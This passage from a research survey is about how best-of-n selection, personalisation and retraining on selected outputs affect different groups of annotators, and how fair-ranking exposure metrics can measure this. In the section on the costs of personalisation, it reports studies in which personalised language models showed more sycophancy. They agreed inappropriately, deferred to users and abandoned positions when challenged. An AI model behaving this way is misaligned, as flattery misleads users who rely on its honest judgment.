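| 10 | 56% / 0.32 | 61% / 0.55 | 54% / 0.25 | 65% / 0.81 |

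With repeated draws, selecting by average taste captures about two-thirds of the available gain at k = 2 and 58% at k = 10. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed rewards, this fraction equals the correlation between a person's own rewards and the score used for selection. A typical Arena user therefore resembles someone whose tastes correlate with the average at about 0.6. Such a person benefits from best-of-n selection with a shared score, but noticeably less than they could.

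These figures are averages over all the simulated users, so they could hide a minority who lose more as k grows.

Drawing candidates from different models widens the gap between selecting by a user's own taste and selecting by average taste. Selecting by the user's taste gains more from ten models than from ten Gemini draws, while selecting by average taste gains slightly less. A selector with no information about the user may therefore waste much of the variety that negatively correlated sampling adds.

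No published study appears to have tracked how satisfied real annotator groups are as n grows under a pooled score. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, come fairly close. They use several people's ratings of the same items to forecast how human-rated quality changes as selection by a fixed score gets stronger. The forecast gain is

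$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

where d is the KL divergence from the original distribution, A measures how well the score tracks human ratings, and a negative B means that the gain starts to level off. A researcher could estimate A and B for one annotator group at a time, but Choi and colleagues average the raters together. They also check the forecast only up to d = 0.1, and best-of-2 already reaches about 0.19 when scores never tie. The Community Alignment dataset couldn't fill the gap either, because it has only four candidates per comparison.

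### How far to trust the estimates

The main weakness of the Arena study is that it uses the same estimated tastes to select responses and judge the results. Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes on the selected responses. If their choice model estimates those tastes wrongly, the same errors will affect both steps, and the personal selector will look better than it is.

The votes also don't show whether tastes vary between people or within the same person over time. If someone likes tables on Monday and dislikes them on Tuesday, the choice model treats this much like a disagreement between two people. Merged preference labels have the same ambiguity, as the running example showed. The ambiguity matters more here because a selector can learn a person's tastes only if those tastes are stable.

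Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users, using only that user's votes, and compared each ranking with the overall one. Each user had voted at least 25 times. The average rank correlation was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates after every contest.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings are a poor guide for most people. But these users submitted an average of 59 different prompts and had 20 models to rank, so a typical user judged each model only about six times. Rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had the same tastes. The two methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests that noise plays a big part. The study makes lasting differences between people plausible but doesn't establish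 how large they are.

The Arena study also does not show which social groups lose, because Fradkin and colleagues did not sort users by age, dialect, religion or anything else. Arena's voters are anonymous and chose to take part, so their tastes may differ from those of other users. The ten models are also well behind those of late 2026, and the researchers emphasize their method more than the exact gains.

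### Learning what a person likes

A real platform would have to learn each user's tastes. In another simulation, Fradkin and colleagues showed each user a series of paired responses, one from the model that currently seemed best for that user and one from another model chosen at random. After 10 comparisons, the selector had closed 29% of the gap between average and personal taste. After 40, it had closed 58% and won 60% of the time against the baseline. The selector starts by treating everyone as average, so at first it serves people with the most unusual tastes worst.

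In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on real people. They assume each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared base rewards, which might measure qualities such as formality or brevity. The system then has to learn only a few weights for each new person, and it chooses the questions whose answers should be most informative.

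Each of 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons to teach the system their tastes, then compared personalised responses with GPT-4o's default responses on 15 more prompts. They preferred the personalised ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This evidence is valuable because people judged the results themselves. But the study did not compare personalised responses with responses chosen for average taste, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning each person's tastes.

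Another option is to ask the user to choose among the candidates. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) generate 20 text responses to a prompt and have the user compare pairs until the system can identify a favourite. The method keeps the number of questions small by assuming that every answer is correct, so a careless click could rule out the best candidate. It also requires the user to read several responses to get one, which few people would want to do for an ordinary question.

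### Stating preferences in the prompt

A platform can also tell the language model what the user likes before it writes anything. Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest tastes of 100 simulated users into at most four plain instructions each, such as keeping answers short or leaving out emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses with these instructions beat its ordinary responses 68% of the time, compared with 65% for personal selection among ten models on the same prompts. Once the platform knows the user's tastes, giving the model instructions requires generating only one response.

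Links account for 42% of the gain from instructions, and the choice model credits links whether or not they work. If links were worth nothing, instructions would win 61% of the time and personal selection 64%. The two methods seem about equally good.

The personal selector and the instructions also work well together. When the selector could choose from both the ordinary and the instructed responses of six models, it won 77% of the time. Replacing the instructed responses with a second ordinary response from each model lowered this to 65%, so the instructions must have produced responses that the models rarely write by default. Elle had little success describing the user to a reward model, but a reward model only scores the candidates and can't add new ones.

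Shenfeld and colleagues found a clearer advantage for learned rewards. On PRISM prompts, responses guided by participants' own written instructions had a win rate of 62% over ordinary responses, while those guided by a reward learned from five comparisons had a win rate of 77%. Language models simulated the users' preferences and judged the responses, so the results may not hold for real people. The instructions in the Arena study had an unfair advantage because they were based on exact knowledge of the simulated users' tastes. When Fradkin and colleagues instead based the instructions on tastes learned from 40 comparisons, 63% of the gain remained.

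### A user who usually disagrees with the majority

Average results give little information about people whose tastes run against the majority's. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked closely at one such user, using data from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), in which eight public reward models simulate users. This user, User 8, agrees with the majority label only 33% of the time.

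Dong and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model and measured how often each predicted a user's choices. The last column averages the results for the other seven users.

| Reward model | User 8 | Other seven users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, trained on majority labels | 35% | 77% |
| Individual, one for each user | 71% | 82% |
| Personalised, shared but with a learned profile of each user | 57% | 88% |
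| Group preference optimisation (GPO), which infers tastes from a few examples | 81% | 71% |

The pooled model predicts user 8's preferences worse than chance, and reversing all its choices would raise its accuracy to 65%. Best-of-n selection with this model would usually steer user 8 towards responses they like less.

The personalised model has the highest average accuracy across all eight users, but for user 8 it is much worse than an individual model. It learns partly from other people's choices, which probably helps users with similar tastes more than someone with opposed tastes. GPO is the most accurate for user 8 but does worse than chance for two others. A developer who compared only average accuracy would choose the personalised model.

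Individual models need a lot of data. Their average accuracy across users was 74% with 1,000 training comparisons and 86% with 100,000. GPO reached 83% for new users with 30 comparisons each, compared with 74% for the pooled model. But GPO did no better than guessing on another dataset, where simulated users had directly opposed preferences. Real people would be harder to learn from than either set of users because their choices are less consistent.

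Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Personalized RewardBench*. For each user's question, they built a pair of responses that were both generally good, but only one met that user's own criteria. The best reward model, which had no information about the user, picked the right response at most 76% of the time in any subject area. Five personalised methods scored between 49% and 68%. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so methods that learn from a person's repeated choices had little data to learn from.

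### What personalisation costs

Giving each person a separate response avoids a lottery between groups, but it can take a lot of computation. Personal selection among ten models means generating ten responses to return one. Fradkin and colleagues also tried assigning each user a single model in advance, which requires only one response per prompt. With tastes learned from 40 choices, this method won just 53% of the time. Any system that learns from past choices must also store them, which creates a privacy risk.

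Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", in which reward models become worse at judging safety and reasoning when they learn individual tastes. In their worst case, individual models' accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning. But a pooled model trained on the same dataset fell further, to 70% and 58%, so the loss seems to come more from the training data than from personalisation.

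The evidence on sycophancy is more worrying. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that adding a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was not the user's, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation made nine models more emotionally validating and deferential. Personalised models playing a social peer also abandoned their positions more often when the user challenged them.

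In both studies, the model that writes the response received personal information, so the results apply most directly to preferences stated in the prompt. Selecting responses by a personal score could cause the same problem if users tend to choose responses that agree with them. A developer could reduce this risk by learning only style preferences, such as length and formatting, but the selector would then not help people whose values differ from the majority's.

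## When the winners become the next training set

Rejection sampling feeds the selected responses back into training, so when a group's preferences lose in one round, that affects which candidates the model generates in the next. This loop can also arise without a developer planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and other developers may train new models on them.

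### How a slight edge compounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop mathematically. In each round, the current model generates n candidates, a judge picks one, and the developer trains the next model on many such picks. The judge picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If p_t(x) is the probability that the model in round t produces response x, then

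$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e^{r(x_i)}}\right]$$

Retraining on the winners multiplies the expected share of a response x by n times the chance that x beats n−1 other candidates from the same model. A response that wins more than 1/n of the time therefore becomes more common, and the next round starts from that higher share.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that, for any n of at least 2, repeating this update eventually removes everything except the responses with the highest reward. The theorem assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the mix of selected responses, and that the original model had some chance of producing the top responses.

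With two styles and a very large candidate pool, each round multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring style by e^gap. In the running example the gap is 0.41, so the odds of a short answer grow 1.5-fold each round. The table shows how often later models write the majority's style if the original model writes both styles equally often.

| Majority among annotators | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
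|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model matches the annotators after one round, but further rounds keep moving it toward the majority's preference. Even a 51% majority eventually takes over, though about ten times more slowly than a 60% majority.

Actual rejection sampling shifts the responses faster because it keeps the top scorer instead of picking at random. If the candidates differ only in style and n is 4, the minority's style falls from 50% of responses to 6% after one round and to 0.002% after two, whatever the size of the majority.

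Mixing in original data slows or stops this process. Suppose responses from the original model, half of them detailed, make up two-thirds of each round's training data. Under the random-picking rule with a large pool, detailed answers then settle at about 45% of the output. If original responses make up only a tenth of the data, detailed answers settle at about 13%. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far the model can drift from the original data, but it applies only if selected responses make up less than 1/n of the training data.

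In their experiments on real data, they trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and rewarded pictures that a classifier recognised as planes. Within ten rounds the generator produced almost only planes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward isn't designed to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier finds some classes easier to recognise. A pooled reward model could likewise push out a group's preferred style by penalising a quality that merely accompanies it. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal.

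### Drawing the reward at random

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, changed one step of this loop. Before each selection, they draw one of two rewards at random, r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1−q. The chosen reward then picks the winner as before. For large pools, each round multiplies the probability of a response x by

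$$q\,m_1(x)+(1-q)\,m_2(x)$$

where m₁(x) is e^{r₁(x)} divided by the average of e^{r₁} over the current model's responses, and m₂(x) is the equivalent for r₂.

In the running example, r₁ could be the group score of the 60 people who like short answers, with q = 0.6, and r₂ the group score of the 40 who like detail. If each group strongly prefers its own style, the top answer under r₁ is nearly always short and the top answer under r₂ is nearly always detailed, as long as the pool contains both kinds. About 60% of the selected answers are short, whatever the current mix. If short answers reach 80% of the model's output, the next round brings them back to about 60%. A pooled score learned from the same 100 people would keep increasing the share of short answers.

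Leakage weakens this correction. It is the support that one group's reward still gives to the other group's style. If r₁ scores its own style Δ points above the other, its leakage κ₁ is e^(−Δ), and κ₂ is the same quantity for r₂. The full theorem also allows for small differences in reward within each style. Falahati and colleagues proved that if the share of r₁'s style settles at a value between 0 and 1, that value lies between

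$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

As leakage approaches zero, both limits approach q. They also proved that neither style disappears if each reward's leakage is smaller than the share of selections it makes (q > κ₁ and 1−q > κ₂).

That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. When there are only two styles and both rewards have the same leakage κ, the update has an exact solution. A style whose reward makes a share s of the selections settles at

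$$\frac{s(1+\kappa)-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

or disappears if this is zero or less. The table gives the minority style's final share.

| Minority's share of selections | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 28% | 9% |
| 30% | 28% | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The minority's style survives only if the minority's share s is greater than 1/(1+e^Δ), which is how often a person with preference gap Δ would choose the style they like less. Small groups therefore need stronger preferences than large ones to keep their style in the model. This is a weakness if the aim is proportional representation, since the style of a 10% group with a moderate preference disappears.

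Falahati and colleagues also describe the mix q as fair in the sense of Nash bargaining, a standard theory of how two parties might split a gain. They measure each group's gain from the outcome where the model produces only the other group's style. Of all mixtures of the two styles, q gives the highest weighted product of these gains. But the theorem compares only mixtures of two fixed styles, so it doesn't show that a mixture is better than a compromise that both groups like fairly well.

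### The 30% share that nearly vanished

In a test with points on a plane, the results closely matched the theorem. The final mix followed q when the two rewards favoured distant points, and the clusters merged into a compromise when the points were close together. This test was easy, however, because the researchers gave the fitted model exactly two clusters from the tenth round on.

The harder image experiment again used CIFAR-10, with two rewards that each favoured one class. In each of 25 rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the selection rule kept 2,500 for retraining. The researchers measured class entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class, 0.693 if the images divide evenly between two classes, and 2.303 if they divide evenly among all ten. The middle column shows what the entropy would be if the two classes had shares of exactly q and 1−q.

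| q | Entropy of an exact q mixture | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.098 |
| 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.791 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.032 |

At q = 0.5 and 0.4, the entropy is higher than two classes could produce at those shares, so some images from other classes must have remained. At q = 0.3, an entropy of 0.036 means at most about 0.6% of images were outside the most common class. A preference that controlled 30% of the selections had almost no effect on the final output. The measured values don't fall steadily with q, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the drop between 0.4 and 0.3 is very large.

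Falahati and colleagues describe this as partial collapse towards the dominant preference, which is quite different from what the theorem predicts. The reward was the classifier's probability for the favoured class multiplied by a constant. If the constant was 5, as in Ferbach and colleagues' plane experiment, the rewards for clear images of the two classes would differ by about 5 points, and leakage would be below 1%. The 30% class should then have settled between 29.5% and 30.2%. Leakage alone could eliminate it only if the reward gap were below about 0.85.

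A small candidate pool could also explain the loss. The theorem assumes a very large pool, whereas a small one may contain no candidate with the rare style. If each reward always picks its own style when it can, a rare style grows only if s × n is greater than 1. A style with a 30% preference needs at least four candidates to grow, and with exactly four it settles at only 12%. With two candidates, it wins only 30% of the pairs that contain both styles, so it eventually disappears. Falahati and colleagues don't report the pool size or the constant for this experiment. But if each of the 50,000 images took part in one selection, there would have been 20 candidates per pick, which is more than enough.

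That leaves the assumption of exact retraining, which is probably the weakest. Repeated retraining may have made the images less clear, so the classifier gave them less distinct rewards and leakage grew. The experiment did not test this, but it seems more likely than a shortage of examples. When five rewards each made 20% of the selections, entropy was 1.687, so most of the five classes probably survived with about 500 images each per round. The 30% class should have had about 750.

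Random drawing also protects only the preferences included in the draw. In another image experiment, the researchers alternated between two learned reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. The images' scores on a third model, which predicts how attractive people find a picture, became almost as uniform as they did under a single reward. A developer who leaves a group out of the draw can't rely on variety among the other groups to protect it.

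### Text experiments

Falahati and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment resembles the running example, because the two preferences differed only in length. Each reward favoured responses close to a different target word count. The researchers retrained a small GPT-2-style model for 20 rounds, drawing each reward half the time. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the response lengths remained, as measured by entropy.

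The high entropy is evidence that the model didn't settle on one compromise length, but it doesn't show that each group got the length it wanted, because a wide spread of lengths between the targets could also produce it. The procedure added new responses to a pool that began with 1,000 human-written passages, and those passages may have helped preserve variety.

A second text experiment retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 30 rounds with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting by either reward alone made the model worse on the other, while alternating equally between the two kept both competitive and preserved more varied wording. Both text experiments used q = 0.5, so they don't show whether a 30% minority would do better in text than it did in images.

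Even successful retraining affects only what the model generates. If the final model writes short answers 60% of the time and the developer then runs best-of-16 with a pooled score, the score's preference for short answers would be enough to make nearly every selected answer short again. A later section covers lotteries over the answers shown to users, which address this selection step.

### When tastes follow the output

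So far, people's preferences have stayed fixed while the model changed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let both change. Their model describes users' shared taste as a list of numbers, w, one for each feature of a response. A response's reward is higher when its features match w. After each round, taste moves part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

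$$w_{t+1}=(1-b)\,w_t+b\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

Here φ̄ is the average list of features and b is the speed of the drift.

They proved that, if training uses only selected responses, any single response can become a stable end point as long as no other response has the same features. If the model already produces that response most of the time and users' tastes are close enough to it, its share approaches 100% and tastes come to match it. Which response wins depends on where the process starts. With enough fixed reference data in every round, the model reaches the same end point from any start.

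The theorem guarantees a single end point only with an extremely large share of reference data. At the selection strength used in the experiments, selected responses must make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiments suggest that much less reference data is enough in practice. In an image experiment, an initial preference for planes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to mostly cats. When real images made up 90% of the data, both runs stayed close to an equal mix.

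The results for text were similar but noisier. The researchers retrained GPT-2 on news stories, starting with a preference for sports, and sports stories made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. Reference data again reduced the concentration. Even when GPT-2 trained only on an equal mix of four topics, it didn't write about them equally often. This is direct evidence that the assumption of exact retraining can fail for language models.

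These experiments provide little evidence about drift. In the main runs, tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round, so selection caused most of the change. In the image experiment, faster drift initially slowed the takeover, because tastes moved towards output that was still varied. Later, it reinforced the takeover.

The model also has one shared taste instead of a separate taste for each group. If people who like detailed answers gradually came to accept short ones, a developer who surveyed them later would find less disagreement and might wrongly conclude that the system had always suited them.

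Wei and colleagues also tested whether they could protect particular classes by choosing the reference data. In the image experiment, they aimed to keep four classes above 8% each. When an equal mix of real images made up half the training data, all four classes ended up below 8%. A mix weighted towards the four classes kept them all above 8%, even though real images made up only a third of the data. In the text experiment, a similar method raised world news from 12% to 14%, just short of the 15% target.

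### Reward models trained on the winners

Developers can also use selected responses to train the next reward model. They often turn a candidate pool into a preference pair by labelling the best response "chosen" and either a random other response or the worst one "rejected". *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs.

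They first considered a simpler case where the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base model. With unlimited data, the learned reward is then

$$r(x)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}n}(x)}{P_{\text{base}}(x)}+\text{constant}$$

This is the logarithm of how much selection increases the response's probability. They proved that it ranks responses in the same order as whoever or whatever picked the winners. When both responses come from the same pool, there is no such exact formula, but the learned reward approaches the corresponding formula as n grows if the scores can't become arbitrarily large.

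Preserving the ranking is reassuring if the original reward model was right, but it also preserves a pooled model's choice of which group's preferences win. The gap between scores, however, depends on n and the base model. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to detailed ones, the pooled model always scores short answers higher, and the base model writes both equally often. If n = 4 and the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base model, short answers win 15 out of 16 comparisons between the two styles. The new reward model then learns a gap of about 2.7, up from 0.41, as if 94% of people preferred short answers. If the rejected response instead comes from the same four samples as the winner, short answers win every such comparison, and the labels don't reflect the preferences of the other 40% at all.

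Choosing at random which group's reward to use for each pick would keep most of the disagreement. In the same example, if the short-answer group's reward were used for 60% of the picks and a newly sampled response served as the rejected one, short answers would win about 59% of the comparisons between styles.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger n when labels are scarce, because wider gaps make each comparison more informative, and a smaller n when labels are plentiful. A large n concentrates the chosen responses near the top of the ranking, so the data contain fewer comparisons among middling ones. Their analysis assumes a single underlying reward, so it doesn't measure how losing these comparisons affects a minority. The harm could be considerable if the minority's favorite responses get only middling pooled scores, because the new reward model would then have few comparisons to learn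 the differences between them from.

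## Measuring how groups fare with exposure metrics from fair ranking

An overall win rate averages over everyone, so a developer needs a separate metric to measure how badly selection treats a particular group. Researchers who study search engines and job sites have worked on a similar problem since about 2018, because a ranking can also turn a tiny lead in score into a large lead in attention. Their metrics carry over to best-of-n selection, but they were designed to protect the items being ranked, and the groups here are made up of annotators, who only have opinions about the items.

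### Exposure and merit

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) describe a website that ranks six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the three women have 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. A score of 0.78 means that 78% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men first. If attention falls with position at the rate that search researchers usually assume, the men get 64% of it and the women 36%.

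An item's exposure is the attention it can expect:

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here P_ij is the probability that item i appears at position j, and v_j is the share of users who look at that position. A group's exposure is the average exposure of its items. The group exposure ratio divides one group's exposure by the other's. In this example it is about 1.8 in favour of the men.

A site could require a ratio of 1. For these applicants that would hardly affect the quality of the ranking, which falls from 3.819 to 3.803 on a standard measure. But if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same requirement would put a nearly irrelevant applicant in roughly every second place. Singh and Joachims therefore also define a ratio of exposure per unit of merit, with a group's average relevance as its merit:

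$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G_0)/\text{Merit}(G_0)}{\text{Exposure}(G_1)/\text{Merit}(G_1)}$$

A value of 1 means that both groups get exposure in proportion to merit. The original ranking scores 1.75.

No single fixed ranking can treat two equally relevant applicants equally, since only one of them can come first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, deal with this by judging a series of rankings together, an approach known as amortised fairness. If A_i is the total attention that item i has received and R_i is its total relevance, both on the same scale, the unfairness of the series is

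$$\sum_i |A_i-R_i|$$

An applicant who got too little attention in one ranking can catch up in the next. Biega and colleagues also set a minimum quality for each ranking, so that catching up doesn't ruin any one user's results.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, instead imagine the same query arriving many times and the system varying its answer. They compare the average exposure ε with a target ε* using a squared loss, which for groups is

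$$\sum_g (\varepsilon_g-\varepsilon^*_g)^2$$

The target can be equal shares, shares in proportion to merit, or each group's share of the population.

### The metrics with one slot

Best-of-n selection returns a single response, so the first position gets all the attention and a response's exposure is its probability of being selected. In a longer ranking, even the last item gets some attention, so exposure in proportion to merit can be impossible when the groups' merits are far apart. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because a group can get any share of the exposure from 0 to 1, provided the candidate pool contains responses for that group.

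In the running example, suppose a group gets the exposure whenever the system returns its preferred kind of answer. The target exposure is (0.6, 0.4), which matches the group sizes. The ratio below is the minority's exposure per person divided by the majority's, so 1 means exposure is proportional to group size and higher values favour the minority.

| What the system returns | Exposure (short, detailed) | Minority-to-majority ratio, per person | Squared loss |
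|---|---|---|---|
| Always a short answer | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Either kind, by coin flip | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Three short and two detailed over five prompts | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0 |
| Always a detailed answer | (0, 1) | no finite value | 0.72 |

For the first row, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. If the base model writes short and long answers equally often and the candidates differ only in length, the loss grows from 0.02 without selection to 0.05 at n = 2, 0.23 at n = 4 and 0.32 at n = 16. If the candidates also differ in other qualities, as in the earlier calculation where best-of-16 returned a short answer 67% of the time, the loss is only 0.01. Selection by a pooled score can therefore come close to proportional exposure, but only by accident.

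The last row shows why the ratio is awkward here. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, compared eleven metrics and pointed out that the exposure ratio has no upper limit. With one slot, the ratio breaks down when one group wins every time, which is the case a developer most needs to measure. The squared loss stays finite, but it doesn't show which group came out ahead, so a developer should report the exposures as well.

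Diaz and colleagues split their loss into a disparity term, a relevance term and a constant. Disparity is the sum of the squared exposures, and relevance is twice the sum of each exposure multiplied by its target. Always returning a short answer has a disparity of 1 and a relevance of 1.2, compared with 0.52 and 1.04 for the three-to-two split. The majority's favourite thus has the best possible relevance, for much the same reason that it has the best win rate, but its higher disparity counts against it.

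The developer has to average the exposures over the five prompts before calculating the loss. A prompt that gets a short answer has a loss of 0.32 by itself, and one that gets a detailed answer has a loss of 0.72. Averaging these losses instead gives 0.48, which wrongly makes taking turns look worse than always siding with the majority.

Expected exposure also differs from what people actually receive. A lottery that picks a short answer with probability 0.6 has zero expected loss under Diaz and colleagues' definition, but over five prompts it produces exactly three short and two detailed answers only 35% of the time, and no detailed answers 8% of the time.

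Exposure metrics can also reintroduce the base model's preferences if they are applied to best-of-n without redefining group size. The original metrics define a group's size as its number of items. If a pool has 13 short answers and 3 detailed ones, equal average exposure per item means returning a detailed answer 3 times in 16, however many people want one. For best-of-n, a group's size has to be the number of people in it.

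### Connecting responses to people

In the job example, the applicants are both the items in the ranking and the people with a claim to fair treatment. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) write in *Fairness in Ranking* that fairness applies mainly to data about people. Singh and Joachims likewise doubt that library books have strong rights when a reader is looking for one. A candidate response is more like a library book than a job applicant, so if a detailed answer is never selected, any unfairness would be to the 40 people who wanted it rather than to the answer.

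The closest existing link between items and readers comes from Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*. They put both the items and the users into groups, and average the squared gap between actual and target exposure over every pairing of a user group U with an item group D:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_d||\mathcal{G}_u|}\sum_{D}\sum_{U}\left(p(\epsilon|D,U)-p^*(\epsilon|D,U)\right)^2$$

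In their illustration, a website has one slot, so it shows each job seeker one job at a time. All the jobs suit everyone, and six versions of the site score equally well on the measure for individuals. But in one version men see only high-paying jobs and women see only low-paying ones, and this difference shows up in the group measure.

If the target in the running example is for each group to see its preferred kind of answer, always returning a short answer gives a loss of 0.5, and a 60/40 lottery gives 0.26. Only a selector that knows who is asking can reach zero, so the measure suits personalised selection better than a shared score. A related standard, envy-freeness, is even less useful here. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) calls a system group-envy-free if no group would be noticeably better off with another group's recommendations.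 A pooled reward model always meets this standard because every group gets the same selection rule.

For a shared selector, the developer has to decide when a selection counts as a success for a group. The developer could credit a group only when its favourite response in the pool wins, or whenever the winner is in the top quarter of the pool by that group's own ranking. *Enumerating Fair Packages for Group Recommendations* (2021) uses a rule like the second, in which a user likes an item if it falls within a chosen top percentage of that user's preferences. The developer could instead average the group's scores for the winning responses. This resembles a measure in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) that divides the value a user gets from a shared recommendation by the value of the user's own ideal list.

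Suppose a pool of eight responses includes a short answer, a detailed answer and a combined one that opens with a short answer and puts the detail below. Both groups like the combined answer almost as much as their favourite, and like the other five responses less. Each group's top quarter then contains two responses. The table gives the majority's credit and then the minority's, with group scores scaled so that each group's favourite is worth 1.

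| What the system returns | Favourite wins | Winner in top quarter | Average group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short answer | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| Short three times, detailed twice | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.68 / 0.52 |
| Always the combined answer | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

Both groups score much higher on average with the combined answer than with taking turns, but counting only favourites makes the combined answer appear to fail both groups, with a squared loss of 0.52. A developer who relied on that count alone could reach a loss of zero and still leave both groups worse off than necessary.

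Under the top-quarter count, the combined answer counts as a win for both groups, but the squared loss is again 0.52, this time because each group gets more than its target. A target of (0.6, 0.4) suits cases where one group's gain is the other's loss. When both can win at once, it makes more sense to count only shortfalls. The loss is then 0 for the combined answer, 0.01 for the coin flip, and 0.16 for always returning the short answer.

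The choice of rule also affects comparisons between different values of n. Random selection would return a group's favourite 25% of the time with 4 candidates and under 2% of the time with 64, so exposure measured by favourites tends to fall as n grows, even if selection has become no less fair. The top-quarter rate for random selection stays at 25%. If each group's top quarter is measured over everything the base model writes, the best of 16 in the earlier 80/20 calculation with independent preferences is in the majority's top quarter about 97% of the time and in the minority's about 40%.

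If the developer instead measures the top quarter within each pool, the count can't show whether the pool lacks responses a group would prefer. If all sixteen responses are secular, a religious reader's top four are secular too. Average group scores can reveal this, but only if they are comparable across prompts and groups. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer would have to fix the scale, for instance by setting the base model's average response to 0 and the group's best response in a large, varied sample to 1.

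The three options also need different data. Favourites are the easiest to collect. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators marked their favourite of four responses, which is enough for the top-quarter rule only because a quarter of four is one. With larger pools, the rule requires a ranking or a good group score. The top-quarter rule is probably still the best default, because it credits compromises and doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

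### Why merit can't come from the pooled score

A target proportional to merit requires a measure of merit. It would be circular to use the pooled reward score that every candidate already has, because we would be judging the selector by the same preferences that made it one-sided.

Ranking research has a milder version of this problem. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevance is known. In a footnote, they say the men's small lead could come from a few employers' gender bias, but they leave that possibility aside. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that researchers adopted relevance as a measure of merit for convenience. Search engineers developed it to put useful results first, which is a different task from deciding who deserves attention. Balagopalan and colleagues also ask whose value a score represents. If crowdworkers supplied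 the labels, that depends on the workers' point of view and the instructions they were given.

"The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking" lists five conditions that a score should meet before it is used to allocate exposure. Better items should score higher, scores should stabilize with enough data, and repeated training runs should agree. Ratios between scores should match ratios in true merit, and unbiased scores should exist for every item. The paper tests relevance scores inferred from simulated clicks on two synthetic datasets and one of Wikipedia articles. The scores met the first three conditions on all three datasets, but their rank correlation with true relevance was only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, and their distribution was wrong every time. The ratios between groups' average scores were more accurate, although this was an easy test because the synthetic groups had equal merit by design.

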